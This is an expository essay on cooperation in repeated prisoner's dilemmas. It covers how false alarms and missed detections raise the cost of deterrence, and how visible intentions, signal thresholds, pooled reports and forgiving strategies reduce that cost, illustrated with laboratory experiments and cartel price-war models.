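# Inspecting intentions or detecting defection: when transparency removes the cost of error in cooperation

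## Repeated cooperation, two kinds of error, and what can be inspected

Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma to study when self-interested parties can cooperate. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation ran the game as an experiment in 1950, and its name comes from the mathematician Albert Tucker's story of two arrested accomplices. Rival firms setting prices and rival states setting defence budgets face much the same choice, usually many times.

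When the same parties meet repeatedly, the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation, provided each can tell whether the other has defected. Often they have to infer this from an error-prone signal, as a shop owner does who finds too little money in the till. This is *noisy detection*. *Inspection* means looking directly at what a partner intends, or at the rule or program that will choose the partner's action. A card player attempts inspection by trying to read a bluff in an opponent's face, and a company does so by asking to see a contractor's source code. Whether inspection avoids the errors of noisy detection depends on the kinds of error each is prone to.

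### From one round to many

Block and Levine (2015), in *Codes of Conduct, Private Information and Repeated Games*, give the game the following payoffs, with player A's listed first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **A defects** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by cooperating and 6 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A gets 1 more by defecting in either case, so A defects. B reasons the same way, and each ends up with 1 when both could have had 5. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. In other words, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 5.

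Now let A and B play round after round. The discount factor, written δ, is the weight of the next round's payoff relative to this round's, so a higher δ means a more patient player. It can equally stand for the chance that another round follows at all, since the arithmetic is the same. Suppose each player sees exactly what the other did, and both follow the rule "cooperate until someone defects, then defect for ever". The literature calls this rule grim trigger; John Nash had already described it in his written comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment. A player who keeps to the rule gets

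5 + 5δ + 5δ² + … = 5/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now gets 6 once and 1 in every round after that:

6 + δ + δ² + … = 6 + δ/(1 − δ).

Keeping to the rule is at least as good as defecting when 5 ≥ 6(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/5. Defecting gains 1 today and loses 4 in every later round, so a player needs little patience to resist it. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, state the general condition as δ ≥ g/(1 + g), where g is the gain from defecting on a cooperator divided by the difference between the payoffs from mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Here g is 1/4, which again gives 1/5.

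The threat is also credible. Once someone has defected, both players expect defection forever, and a player who went back to cooperating alone would get 0 instead of 1. The argument requires that the players not know which round is the last. If they knew, they would both defect in that round because they could no longer be punished for it, and therefore also in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

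The existence of a cooperative equilibrium doesn't guarantee cooperation, because permanent defection is also an equilibrium at every value of δ. Aoyagi and colleagues had subjects play a version of the game with average payoffs of 42.2 for mutual cooperation, 19.8 for mutual defection, 50.2 for a lone defector and 11.8 for a lone cooperator. They set δ at 0.9, well above the grim trigger threshold of about 0.26 for those payoffs. In the last four games of each session, when subjects had experience, those who saw each other's actions perfectly still cooperated in only 65% of opening rounds.

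When observation is perfect, grim trigger's very harsh punishment does no harm, because nobody who follows the rule ever sets it off. Once detection can err, the same punishment falls on partners who cooperated.

### False alarms, misses and where they come from

The false alarm rate, f, is the probability that a signal flags a cooperating partner as a defector, as when an honest cashier's till is short because of a miscount. The hit rate, h, is the probability that the signal flags a partner who did defect. The miss rate is 1 − h. A miss occurs when, for example, a cashier pockets a banknote on a day when a customer has overpaid by the same amount, so the till balances. In the noisy versions of Aoyagi and colleagues' experiment, the signal matched the other player's action with probability 0.9, so f was 0.1 and h was 0.9. Neither rate means much alone. An employer who suspects every cashier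 has a hit rate of 1 but also a false alarm rate of 1, so the suspicion doesn't help distinguish thieves from honest cashiers.

The probability that a flagged partner has defected depends on how common defection is, not only on f and h. Suppose f = 0.1, h = 0.9, and partners defect one time in twenty. Out of 1,000 encounters, the signal then flags 45 defectors and 95 cooperators, so about two thirds of the accusations are false. If everybody cooperates, every accusation is false. A player in a well-functioning partnership can work this out but still has to punish some flags, because otherwise the partner could defect without consequences.

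In an *execution error*, an intended action comes out as a different one, as when a tenant orders a transfer for the shared rent and the bank's system drops it. In an *observation error*, somebody misperceives an action or an intention, as when the transfer arrives but the flatmate overlooks it on the statement. The flatmate is out of pocket in the first case but only believes so in the second. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, call these errors misimplementation and misperception, but deliberately treat both as noise. Their examples include an e-mail that goes unanswered because the network is down and a colleague who comes to a meeting unprepared because the neighbours had a loud party.

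It is useful to distinguish the two kinds of error because they leave different people unaware of what went wrong. Somebody whose train was late knows that the other person has been waiting, and can apologise or make it up next time. The economist Robert Sugden modelled players like this, who notice their own mistakes when their opponents do not, and atone by cooperating more than usual afterwards. After an observation error, the person suspected of defecting may not know there is anything to explain.

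Signals also differ in who receives them. A *public signal* is seen by all players, who also know that everyone sees it, as when two co-owners of a café read the same monthly accounts. Only one player sees a *private signal*, as when a shopkeeper notices her own sales falling and wonders whether the rival across the street is giving secret discounts. A public signal can still be imprecise. In a partnership game from MIT OpenCourseWare, both partners see whether the period went well or badly. A good result is more likely when more of them work, but a bad one gives no information about which of them shirked.

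A public signal gives players a common starting point for punishment. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, traces the mathematical difficulty of private signals to the lack of such shared information. Suppose A is confident that B is cooperating and will retaliate at the first bad signal. A then receives a bad signal about B, takes it for noise, and knows that B is unaware of it. A does better to ignore the signal, because B would probably see punishment as a defection and retaliate, while cooperation will probably continue if A does nothing. But B can predict this and defect once at little risk. With private signals, therefore, certain cooperation combined with immediate punishment cannot be an equilibrium, and the equilibria that do support some cooperation require players to randomise with finely adjusted probabilities.

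People seem less troubled by this than the theory predicts. Aoyagi and colleagues compared a treatment in which each subject saw only the signal about the partner with one in which subjects saw actions perfectly. Late in the session, subjects with private signals cooperated in 61% of opening rounds, statistically indistinguishable from the 65% under perfect observation.

### What a partner might see

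A shopkeeper waiting for a delivery might be able to inspect any of four things about the supplier, and each would settle a different doubt.

| What the shopkeeper sees | In this example | Doubt it settles | Doubt it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome | The shelf is empty | None about the supplier | Whether the supplier sent the goods |
| The act | No van left the depot | Observation error about the act | Whether the supplier meant to send one |
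| The intention behind this round's act | Today's dispatch order | Doubt caused by execution error | What the supplier will do next time |
| The whole strategy | The supplier's standing rule for all customers | What the supplier means to do in every situation | Whether the supplier will keep to the rule |

Noisy detection usually means inferring defection from outcomes. In *Noisy Payoffs in Prisoner's Dilemma*, Evans and Sesmero ran a repeated game with noisy payoffs and found less cooperation than in a game without noise. They attribute the drop to players misjudging each other's actions, which made it harder to answer defection with defection.

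Seeing an act clearly prevents misperception of the act itself, but can still mislead observers about the intention behind it. Van Lange and colleagues cite an example from the political scientists Wu and Axelrod, in which a South Korean airliner strayed over the Soviet Union by mistake. Soviet forces shot it down, killing all 269 people aboard, and a short, sharp rise in Cold War tension followed. A better radar picture would have confirmed that the airliner was in Soviet airspace without showing that the intrusion was unintentional.

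Courts consider intent when they distinguish manslaughter from murder, although the victim dies in both cases. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2013), in *It's the thought that counts*, use this example and that of hedge fund managers, whose investors can see both their positions and their results. In the experiment, each intended move had a 1/8 chance of turning into its opposite, and in the main treatments subjects saw both what their partner had intended and what had happened. Rand and his colleagues point out that, in theory, players in such a game do best to ignore what happened and respond only to intentions, which gives the same equilibrium as a game without errors.

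The payoffs 5, 1, 6 and 0 show why. With the same 1/8 chance of a slip, two players who both mean to cooperate average 4.5 a round. A player who means to defect on a partner who means to cooperate averages 5.25, and two players who both mean to defect average 1.5. Suppose both follow the rule "cooperate until someone *intends* to defect, then defect for ever". Intending to defect now gains 0.75 in the current round and loses 3 in every later round, compared with 1 and 4 without slips. Both figures are a quarter smaller, so the rule still holds from δ = 1/5 upwards, and no accident ever triggers a punishment. Slips still lower the average payoff from cooperation by half a point per round, because making intentions visible removes the doubt that a slip causes but doesn't prevent the slip.

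The view of a strategy differs from the other three because a player can have it before anybody acts. That matters most in a single round, where even a perfect view of the partner's act doesn't help. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Whoever gets help first gains nothing by returning it, so neither helps and both lose their harvest. But if A could see that B's rule is to copy whatever A does, A would get 5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A would then do better by cooperating, even without any future rounds.

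The philosopher David Gauthier used the term *transparency* for having intentions that are completely visible to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody claims humans are fully transparent, but that people predict one another often enough to suggest they are at least "translucent". It also raises two difficulties that would remain even with full transparency. The first is that rules that refer to each other may have no consistent result. For example, if one player's rule is "do the same as the other" and the other's is "do the opposite", no pair of actions satisfies both. Programs that read each other's code also have to solve this problem. The second is that a player who has displayed a cooperative intention may still gain by dropping it when the time comes. Subjects in the experiment by Rand and colleagues could not do this, because the intention on display was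 a choice they had already entered into a computer, whereas a person can still change a stated or visible plan for tomorrow.

Block and Levine assume away the problem of broken intentions by having their players commit, before play, to a code of conduct, which is a rule for how to act on each possible reading of the partner. The reading can still be wrong. Each player privately receives one of two signals, meaning roughly "we are using the same code" or "we are using different codes". The second signal, a warning, appears with a probability corresponding to f when the codes are the same and to h when they differ. The false alarms and misses that made conduct hard to judge therefore also occur when players read intentions.

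If a player can inspect a partner's intentions infallibly, and the partner is bound by what the inspection reveals, the player no longer has to infer guilt from a signal and so has no reason to punish the innocent. If the inspection can err, the player has replaced one error-prone signal with another. This helps only if the new signal has better values of f and h than the old one, or adds something that a record of conduct could not supply.

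## What noisy detection of defection costs

When defectors are rare, most alarms are false even if the signal is fairly accurate. If d is the share of partners who defect, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged partner has defected as

dh / (dh + (1 − d)f).

Suppose 1% of partners defect, and the signal flags 90% of defectors (h = 0.9) and 5% of cooperators (f = 0.05). Out of 10,000 encounters, 100 are with defectors, and the signal flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 cooperators, so only 90 of the 585 alarms are correct, or about 15%. Catching every defector would raise that share to 17%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.005 instead would raise it to 65%.

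### Punishing partners who did nothing wrong

If the threat of punishment deters everyone, d is 0 and every alarm is false, but the players still have to act on some alarms to maintain the threat. They can do so without believing that their partner defected. If A expects B to defect after an alarm, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so A defects too. But both would be better off if they agreed to ignore the alarm. Partners who can talk after an alarm will be tempted to agree to this, and if they foresee that they will, the threat no longer deters them. Models of this kind usually assume that the players don't renegotiate.

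In 1984 the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter used this logic to explain price wars. Members of a cartel hold back output to keep the price high, and each could gain by secretly selling more. Firms observe the market price but not their competitors' output (Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler, 2024, *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*). A low price may therefore mean that a member has cheated or that demand was weak. In Green and Porter's model, the firms fix a trigger price in advance. When the price falls below it, they all produce as much as they would without a cartel for a set number of periods, then cut output again. No firm cheats in equilibrium, so every price war follows a fall in demand. These price wars sustain the cartel, even though they might look like its collapse, because without them members would have no reason to keep to their quotas.

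### The cost of deterrence

Suppose A and B see a single public signal after each round. It raises an alarm with probability f if both cooperated and with probability h if one of them defected, but it doesn't show which one. After an alarm, they hold a public lottery and switch to permanent defection with probability r. Otherwise they carry on as before. The lottery lets them set r so that the punishment is just severe enough to deter defection.

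Let X be the expected cost of an alarm to each player, in points. Defecting gains 1 point and raises the probability of an alarm from f to h, so it doesn't pay as long as (h − f)X is at least 1. The mildest punishment that deters therefore has X = 1/(h − f). Players who always cooperate still set off an alarm with probability f, which costs them fX per round. Their average payoff is

V = 5 − f/(h − f).

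The longer derivation also shows how patient the players must be. Counting future rounds at their discounted weight, a player who cooperates gets

V = 5(1 − δ) + δ[V − fr(V − 1)],

because each false alarm has probability r of replacing V with 1 for ever. A player who defects once gets

6(1 − δ) + δ[V − hr(V − 1)].

Setting the two equal gives δr(V − 1) = (1 − δ)/(h − f), and putting this into the first equation gives the formula for V.

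The discount factor has dropped out. More patient players fear permanent defection more, so a smaller r is enough to deter them, and the two effects cancel. With f = 0.1 and h = 0.8, for example, players with δ = 0.9 need to end cooperation after about one alarm in 24. With δ = 0.99, one in 267 is enough. But r can't exceed 1, so players need a minimum of patience:

δ ≥ 1/(1 + 4h − 5f).

| False alarm rate f | Hit rate h | Average payoff | Lowest δ that works |
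|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 4.86 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 4.50 | 0.59 |
| 0.01 | 0.3 | 4.97 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 5 | 0.45 |

A signal that catches 30% of defections and falsely accuses 1% of cooperators gives a better payoff than one that catches 80% and falsely accuses 10%. If the signal never accuses a cooperator, misses don't lower the equilibrium payoff. They only raise the patience required, from 0.2 for a perfect signal to about 0.45 when the detection rate h is 0.3. A defector would then escape detection 70% of the time, but the remaining risk is enough to deter sufficiently patient players. If h is no more than 1.25 times the false-alarm rate f, false alarms would cancel the whole gain from cooperating, and no amount of patience helps.

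Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, obtain the same formula for a game in which one long-lived player faces a succession of short-lived opponents. They write the loss as pg/(q − p), where p and q are the probabilities of punishment after good and bad behaviour and g is the gain from cheating. This equals f/(h − f) when g = 1, and their condition on patience also reduces to the one given here. They call their game essentially equivalent to the partnership game analysed in 1991 by Dilip Abreu, Paul Milgrom and David Pearce, who write the loss as g/(h/f − 1), where h/f is the likelihood ratio. This also equals f/(h − f) when g = 1.

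Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce considered only symmetric equilibria, in which both players always face the same future. Within that class, changing the form of the punishment doesn't reduce the loss. For example, with f = 0.1, h = 0.8 and δ = 0.9, A and B could replace the small risk of permanent defection with a single round of mutual defection after about 41% of alarms, a short version of Green and Porter's price war. This would deter defection just as well, and the average payoff would still be 4.86.

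Punishing more than necessary, however, greatly reduces payoffs. If the same players answered every alarm with permanent defection (grim trigger), they would average 3.1. With δ = 0.99 they would average only 1.4, because patient players give more weight to distant rounds, and by then a false alarm has almost certainly ended their cooperation.

### Where to set the alarm

Players can often choose how bad a result must be before they react to it. Suppose two partners share a till. Honest mistakes make its daily balance vary around zero in a bell curve with a standard deviation of £10, and a partner who defects takes £10. They could react to any shortage above £10, or only to larger ones.

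| Shortage that counts as an alarm | f | h | Average payoff | Lowest δ that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over £10 | 0.159 | 0.5 | 4.54 | 0.45 |
| Over £20 | 0.023 | 0.159 | 4.83 | 0.66 |
| Over £30 | 0.0013 | 0.023 | 4.94 | 0.92 |

The best of these rules for very patient partners is the £30 cut-off, which catches about one theft in 44. A shortage of more than £30 is about 17 times as likely after a theft as on an honest day, whereas a shortage of more than £10 is only about three times as likely. Fudenberg and Levine's general rule is to choose the cut-off with the highest ratio of (h − f) to f among those that the players are patient enough to use. When the signal follows a bell curve, this ratio has no upper limit, so the loss shrinks towards zero as δ approaches 1. If the signal can take only a few values and a cooperator can produce any of them, the loss never falls below a fixed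 amount, however patient the players are.

Patience can therefore partly make up for a poor signal. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, study this relationship more generally, for both public and private signals. They derive a simple upper bound on the strength of players' incentives that depends on discounting, the precision of monitoring and how much payoffs vary in equilibrium.

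### Delaying and pooling reports

Whether partners gain from checking on each other more often depends partly on the kind of news they receive. Suppose a customer complains on 1% of days when both partners work (f) and on 3% of days when one of them shirks (h). Then f/(h − f) is 0.5. If the partners check every hour instead of every day, f and h shrink in the same proportion, so the ratio and the loss stay the same.

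Now suppose the only news is good. An order arrives on 3% of days when both work and on 1% when one shirks. The bad sign is a day without an order, which has probability 0.97 if both work and 0.99 if one shirks. The formula gives a loss of 48.5, far more than the 4 points that cooperation is worth, so daily checks can't support cooperation. Hourly checks would be worse, since most hours pass without an order whatever anyone does. Fudenberg and Levine, extending a result of Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, show that as the time between checks shrinks to zero, rare bad events can still support some cooperation but rare good events cannot.

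Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce also found that partners can gain by receiving their information late and in batches. With f = 0.1 and h = 0.3, the average payoff is 4.5 if reports come every round. Suppose A and B instead see their reports in pairs, after every second round, and punish only if both are alarms. If they cooperate throughout, the probability of punishment is 0.01. A player who defects in one of the two rounds raises it to 0.03. To deter this, the punishment has to take away 50 points instead of 5, but cooperators now lose only 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 points every two rounds, or 0.25 per round, so they average about 4.75. Defecting in both rounds is also deterred, because it gains 2 points but raises the probability of punishment to 0.09, which adds 4 points to the expected loss.

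The reports must be delayed, because a player who learned after the first round that there had been no alarm could defect in the second without risk. Only patient players can use pooling, because it relies on rare but heavy punishments. In this example δ has to be at least about 0.94, compared with 0.59 when reports arrive every round. Pooling over more rounds divides the loss by the number of rounds but requires still more patience.

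With perfect monitoring, lowering the interest rate, shortening the rounds and speeding up the reports all have the same effect. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce showed that when monitoring is imperfect, a lower interest rate always makes cooperation easier, but shorter rounds or faster reports make it harder if the rate is already low.

### Forgiving strategies

Players who don't use lotteries or batches can still limit the damage by forgiving. Tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's last action, shows how much this matters. Without errors, two players who follow it cooperate forever and get 5. With errors, each intended action has a small chance of coming out as its opposite.

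Suppose A slips and defects. In the next round B copies the defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation, and in the round after that they swap roles. Each player's payoff alternates between 6 and 0, averaging 3, until one of them slips again. The second slip either restores mutual cooperation or leads to mutual defection, which lasts until the next slip. In the long run all four combinations of actions are equally common, so each player averages (5 + 0 + 6 + 1)/4 = 3. This long-run average is the same for any positive error rate, because rarer errors only postpone the decline.

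A player of *generous* tit-for-tat always cooperates after the partner has cooperated, and forgives a defection with a fixed probability q. When A plays this strategy, a partner who defects gains 1 point, then loses 5 in the next round if A responds by withholding cooperation. Defecting brings no net gain on average as long as 5(1 − q) is at least 1, so q can be as high as 0.8. This limit assumes patient players and rare slips. With δ = 0.9, it falls to about 0.78.

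At exactly this limit, the partner neither gains nor loses by defecting. If both players forgive at that rate, each is always indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so neither has a reason to abandon the strategy. This is a simple case of the finely adjusted randomisation that Kandori describes for private signals. Below the limit, each player would do better by never punishing.

With slips in one round out of a hundred, two players who forgive 80% of defections average 4.95. If nobody retaliated, the slips would still lower the average to 4.96, so punishment lowers it by only about 0.01 more. The formula f/(h − f) also gives about 0.01 for f = 0.01 and h = 0.99.

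Another error-correcting strategy is win-stay-lose-shift, which means cooperating if both players made the same move in the last round and defecting otherwise. After a slip, both players defect once, then cooperate again. With slips in one round out of a hundred, they average 4.88. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber noted in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* that evolutionary game theorists favour this strategy, but suspected that most people would find it odd to resume cooperating just after both sides had defected.

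Both remedies are vulnerable to partners who always defect. Against a player who forgives 80% of defections, such a partner averages 5, the same as a faithful cooperator would, while the forgiving player averages 0.2. Against win-stay-lose-shift, the defector averages 3.5 and the other player 0.5. How much a player can safely forgive therefore depends on how many partners always defect.

### Making the flagged player pay

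The loss of f/(h − f) arises because A and B are punished together, so both lose. Suppose instead that there were a separate signal for each player and they could fine each other. With f = 0.1 and h = 0.3, a fine of 5 points, paid to the partner, would be just enough to deter defection. Each honest player would pay an average of 0.5 points per round in undeserved fines and receive 0.5 from the other. False alarms would be as common as before, but the fines would cancel out and both players would average 5 points.

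Cartels for products such as citric acid, lysine and vitamins have used a similar arrangement. Aoyagi and colleagues, citing work by Harrington and Skrzypacz, report that the members went to great lengths to share their sales figures with each other and used sales between firms to transfer profits.

Players who can't pay fines can transfer future payoffs instead. Suppose A and B cooperate in most rounds, but in a few they take turns being the only one to defect. After a flag against A, B could take over one of A's turns. A would get 0 instead of 6 in that round and B would get 6 instead of 0, so the punishment would move points from A to B without reducing their total. Rounds with a lone defector yield 6 points between the two players instead of the 10 they would get by cooperating, but the more patient the players are, the smaller the share of such rounds they need.

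In 1994 Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin proved a general result of this kind, a version of the *folk theorem* in game theory. If players are patient enough and the public signals meet certain conditions, equilibrium payoffs can come as close as one likes to those of full cooperation. The main condition is that the signals respond differently to a defection by A and a defection by B, so that the players can tell, at least statistically, which of them to punish. Fudenberg and Levine stress that the conditions are purely qualitative. A signal that is only slightly more likely to point to the defector than to the other player is enough if the players are patient enough, though weaker signals require more patience.

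The theorem doesn't help when the signal can't distinguish one player's defection from another's, as with a common market price or the result of joint work, or when one side is made up of short-lived partners, such as passing customers, whom nobody can reward later. Insisting on equal treatment can have the same effect, because players who are always treated alike can't shift future payoffs from the deviator to the others, even when signals identify the deviator. In all these cases, deterrence has to rely on punishments that waste part of the gain from cooperating.

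### Noise in the laboratory

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 subjects at Harvard play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which each round had a 7/8 chance of leading to another. Cooperating cost the player something and gave the partner 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times as much, depending on the treatment. (The payoffs 5, 1, 6 and 0 give a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5.) In the main treatments, each intended move had a 1/8 chance of being reversed. Subjects learned when their own move had been reversed, but they saw only their partner's actual move, not the intended one.

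When the ratio was 1.5, permanent defection was the only equilibrium, and subjects cooperated 32% of the time. At the higher ratios, where cooperation was possible in equilibrium, they cooperated 49–61% of the time. To measure the effect of noise, the researchers also ran the ratio of 4 with fewer slips or none. Subjects cooperated 78% of the time without slips, 82% with a slip rate of 1/16 and 59% with a rate of 1/8, so noise apparently reduced cooperation only at the higher rate. Aoyagi and colleagues point out that slips also change the expected payoffs, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of noise.

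Noise made subjects more tolerant. In the noisy treatments where cooperation was possible in equilibrium, they cooperated in 63–77% of the rounds right after a partner's first defection, compared with 13–42% in comparable games without slips. Many said afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt the first time and retaliated only after two or three defections. The most common cooperative strategies followed this pattern, and few subjects used tit-for-tat or win-stay-lose-shift.

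Waiting for a second defection makes sense if some partners always defect and the others never mean to. With 1% defectors, h = 0.9 and f = 0.05, one flag means a 15% chance that the partner is a defector, and two independent flags raise it to 77%. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one attempt to repeat the experiment, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, and lists it as successful.

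Aoyagi and colleagues avoided the problem with the payoffs by keeping them the same on average in every treatment. They too found more tolerance under noise. All of the most common cooperative strategies under noisy signals overlooked a first defection, while none of those under perfect observation did. In the published version, they conclude that these changes reduce the effect of noise on efficiency. This helps explain why subjects with private signals cooperated in almost as many opening rounds as those with perfect observation.

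Evans and Sesmero got a much less encouraging result. They ran the game with 80 subjects, 36 of them in the noisy treatment, and set δ at 0.9. Mutual cooperation paid 48, mutual defection 25, a lone defector 60 and a lone cooperator 13. In the noisy treatment, the computer added a random amount between −24 and 24 to each player's payoff, so a cooperator who received between 24 and 37 points couldn't tell from that alone what the partner had done. Subjects cooperated 68% of the time without noise and 40% with it. Both groups cooperated at similar rates in the first round, but with experience subjects learned to cooperate more without noise and less with it. When the payoff was ambiguous, subjects misjudged their partner's action about a third of the time. Many of them settled on permanent defection, and those who did react to their partner tended to be unforgiving.

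Aoyagi and colleagues' subjects knew that their signal was correct nine times in ten, while Evans and Sesmero's subjects had to work out for themselves what a payoff implied. People may find it easier to allow for noise when they know how much there is. But the two experiments also differed in their payoffs and in what subjects learned about their partners, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

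Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler tested whether people do better when signal errors cannot make one member of a cooperating pair look like a lone defector. Their 144 subjects, of whom they analysed 136, played games with δ = 0.8 and average payoffs of 26 for mutual cooperation, 16 for mutual defection, 34 for a lone defector and 8 for a lone cooperator. Both players saw a signal about each player's action, and each signal was wrong with probability 0.2. In one treatment, the errors were independent. In the other, the two signals always matched if the players had chosen the same action, even when both signals were wrong. If the actions differed, the errors were independent. A mismatch in this treatment therefore meant that exactly one player had defected. Before each game, the partners could chat for two minutes.

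With matched signals, players who treat a mismatch as an alarm have f = 0 and h = 0.68. Full cooperation is then an equilibrium for any δ of at least 0.54, and false alarms cause no loss. With independent signals, players who treat any bad signal as an alarm have f = 0.36 and h = 0.84. Multiplying the cost formula by the 8 points a defector gains here gives a loss of 6 points out of 26, and full cooperation requires a δ of at least 0.81. Bao and colleagues derive the same two thresholds by a different method. They chose δ = 0.8 so that cooperation would be an equilibrium with the matched signals but fall just short of one with the independent signals.

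Subjects nevertheless cooperated about equally often in the two treatments, 78% of the time with matched signals and 79% with independent ones. The researchers estimate that 56% of subjects with matched signals did use strategies that reacted to a mismatch, most of them by defecting for the rest of the game. These punishments were frequent because some subjects did defect. In the last three games, cooperation fell by 19 percentage points over the first five rounds with matched signals, compared with 9 points with independent ones.

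Subjects with independent signals reacted much more mildly to bad signals. When a subject had cooperated and only the signal about the partner was bad, 79% cooperated again in the next round, compared with 33% of those with matched signals, for whom this combination proved that the partner had defected. An estimated 76% of the subjects with independent signals cooperated regardless of their signals. Bao and colleagues can't fully explain this leniency. They suggest that chatting beforehand may have made subjects care more about each other, and that cooperation may have survived because δ was so close to the level at which cooperating would have been an equilibrium.

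## Seeing the intention behind a failed act

Suppose one flatmate's share of the rent doesn't arrive, but he can show the other the transfer order that the bank failed to process. Although the money is still missing, the other flatmate would have no reason to withhold her share next month, because the order proves that he meant to pay.

### Why players can ignore accidents

In the game with payoffs 5, 1, 6 and 0, grim trigger applied to intentions requires players to be no more patient when they slip at a rate of 1/8 than when they never slip. The same holds at any slip rate e below one half. Slips multiply the consequences of every intention by 1 − 2e, and this factor cancels when a player compares the gain from intending to defect with the later loss. Players who always intend to cooperate average 5 − 4e.

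Neither player has a reason to react to an accidental defection. If A's future conduct depends only on intentions, an accident doesn't change what A will do next. Punishing A wouldn't make accidents less likely, since A can't control them. The punishment would also be an intended defection, so A would retaliate.

How much players gain from seeing intentions depends on what they would have done otherwise. The averages below assume a slip rate of 1/8 and δ = 7/8.

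| Rule that both players follow | What they react to | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger or tit-for-tat | Intentions | 4.50 |
| Tit-for-tat that forgives just under 70% of defections | Acts | 4.38 |
| Tit-for-tat | Acts | 3.55 |
| Grim trigger | Acts | 2.64 |

Slips reduce the payoff by half a point in any case, and grim trigger applied to acts reduces it by almost two more, because at least one player slips in nearly one round in four and a slip ends the cooperation. Players can recover most of this further loss by forgiving as often as they can while still deterring defection. Visible intentions therefore add only about 0.12 points here to what two players could achieve with such forgiveness. They also protect a player against a partner who always means to defect, because the player can see this and stop cooperating after one round.

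The advantage is much larger when there is less to gain from cooperating. Rand and colleagues used a low-return game in which mutual cooperation paid 1, mutual defection 0, a lone defector 3 and a lone cooperator −2, with the same slip rate and δ. If intentions are hidden, a player whose partner follows grim trigger averages 0.41 by following it too and 0.44 by always defecting, so grim trigger isn't an equilibrium. If intentions are visible and the partner's grim trigger responds to them, the player averages 0.88 by following the rule and 0.41 by always defecting.

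Players may still fail to reach this equilibrium. Rand and colleagues note that a player who expects others to react to outcomes does best to react to outcomes too. For example, if A expects B to punish an accident, A may defect right after it in self-defence, which makes B's punishment look sensible.

### The experiment with visible intentions

Rand and colleagues tested whether people would overlook accidents. They compared the main treatments, in which subjects saw their partner's intentions, with controls that either hid the partner's choice or had no accidents.

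The researchers used two sets of payoffs. In the low-return game, cooperating gave the partner 1.5 times what the cooperator gave up. In the high-return game, it gave the partner four times what the cooperator gave up, and the payoffs were 6 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 8 for a lone defector and −2 for a lone cooperator. Cooperation can be an equilibrium in both games if intentions are visible, but only in the high-return game if they are hidden.

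The data came from 338 subjects at Harvard, 84 of whom saw intentions. Subjects played 8 to 11 games on average, each about eight rounds long, and changed partners between games. The researchers analysed the last four games of each session, when subjects were experienced.

| Share of all choices that were cooperative | Low return | High return |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden intentions | 32% | 59% |
| Visible intentions | 60% | 75% |
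| No slips | 49% | 78% |

Making intentions visible raised cooperation by 28 percentage points at the low return and 16 at the high one, both statistically significant differences. Cooperation with visible intentions did not differ significantly from cooperation without slips at either return, so the apparent advantage of 60% over 49% may be chance. In opening rounds, visible intentions raised cooperation from 54% to 75% at the low return. The rise from 76% to 86% at the high return wasn't significant.

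Subjects who saw intentions, and those who played without slips, cooperated more often in opening rounds as the session went on. Subjects who played with slips and couldn't see intentions showed no such trend.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Five of the six treatments had only two or three sessions, and the analysis couldn't account for subjects in the same session influencing each other. The figures for hidden intentions, and for the high return without slips, came from the earlier experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, which matched partners differently. Rand and colleagues cite a survey of almost 40,000 observations in which the matching procedure made no difference to cooperation.

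### How subjects used what they saw

When a partner's intention and act conflicted, the subject's next choice matched the intention 84% of the time at the low return and 80% at the high one.

The researchers also estimated which mixture of 17 candidate strategies best explained the choices. Strategies that ignored outcomes made up 77% of the mixture at the low return and 69% at the high one. These shares include subjects who always cooperated or always defected. Excluding them leaves a little over half of all subjects, at either return, who reacted only to intentions.

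At the low return, the most common strategies were grim trigger applied to intentions (26%), tit-for-tat applied to intentions (20%) and permanent defection (18%). At the high return, no strategy clearly dominated. The more common ones included a grim trigger activated only after two consecutive rounds with an intended defection (18%), a tit-for-tat activated only after three (16%) and the standard grim trigger applied to intentions (14%).

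Subjects also used simpler strategies when they could see intentions. About three quarters of the cooperative strategies at the low return, and four fifths at the high one, depended on nothing earlier than the previous round, compared with 43% at both returns when intentions were hidden. At the high return, 59% of cooperative strategies were lenient, meaning that they did not punish a first defection, compared with 81% when intentions were hidden and about half when there were no errors. Rand and colleagues conclude that many subjects in the earlier experiment had used long memories and second chances to work out what their partners intended. At the low return, subjects who saw intentions were no less lenient than those who didn't, perhaps because lenient players lose less when most partners cooperate.

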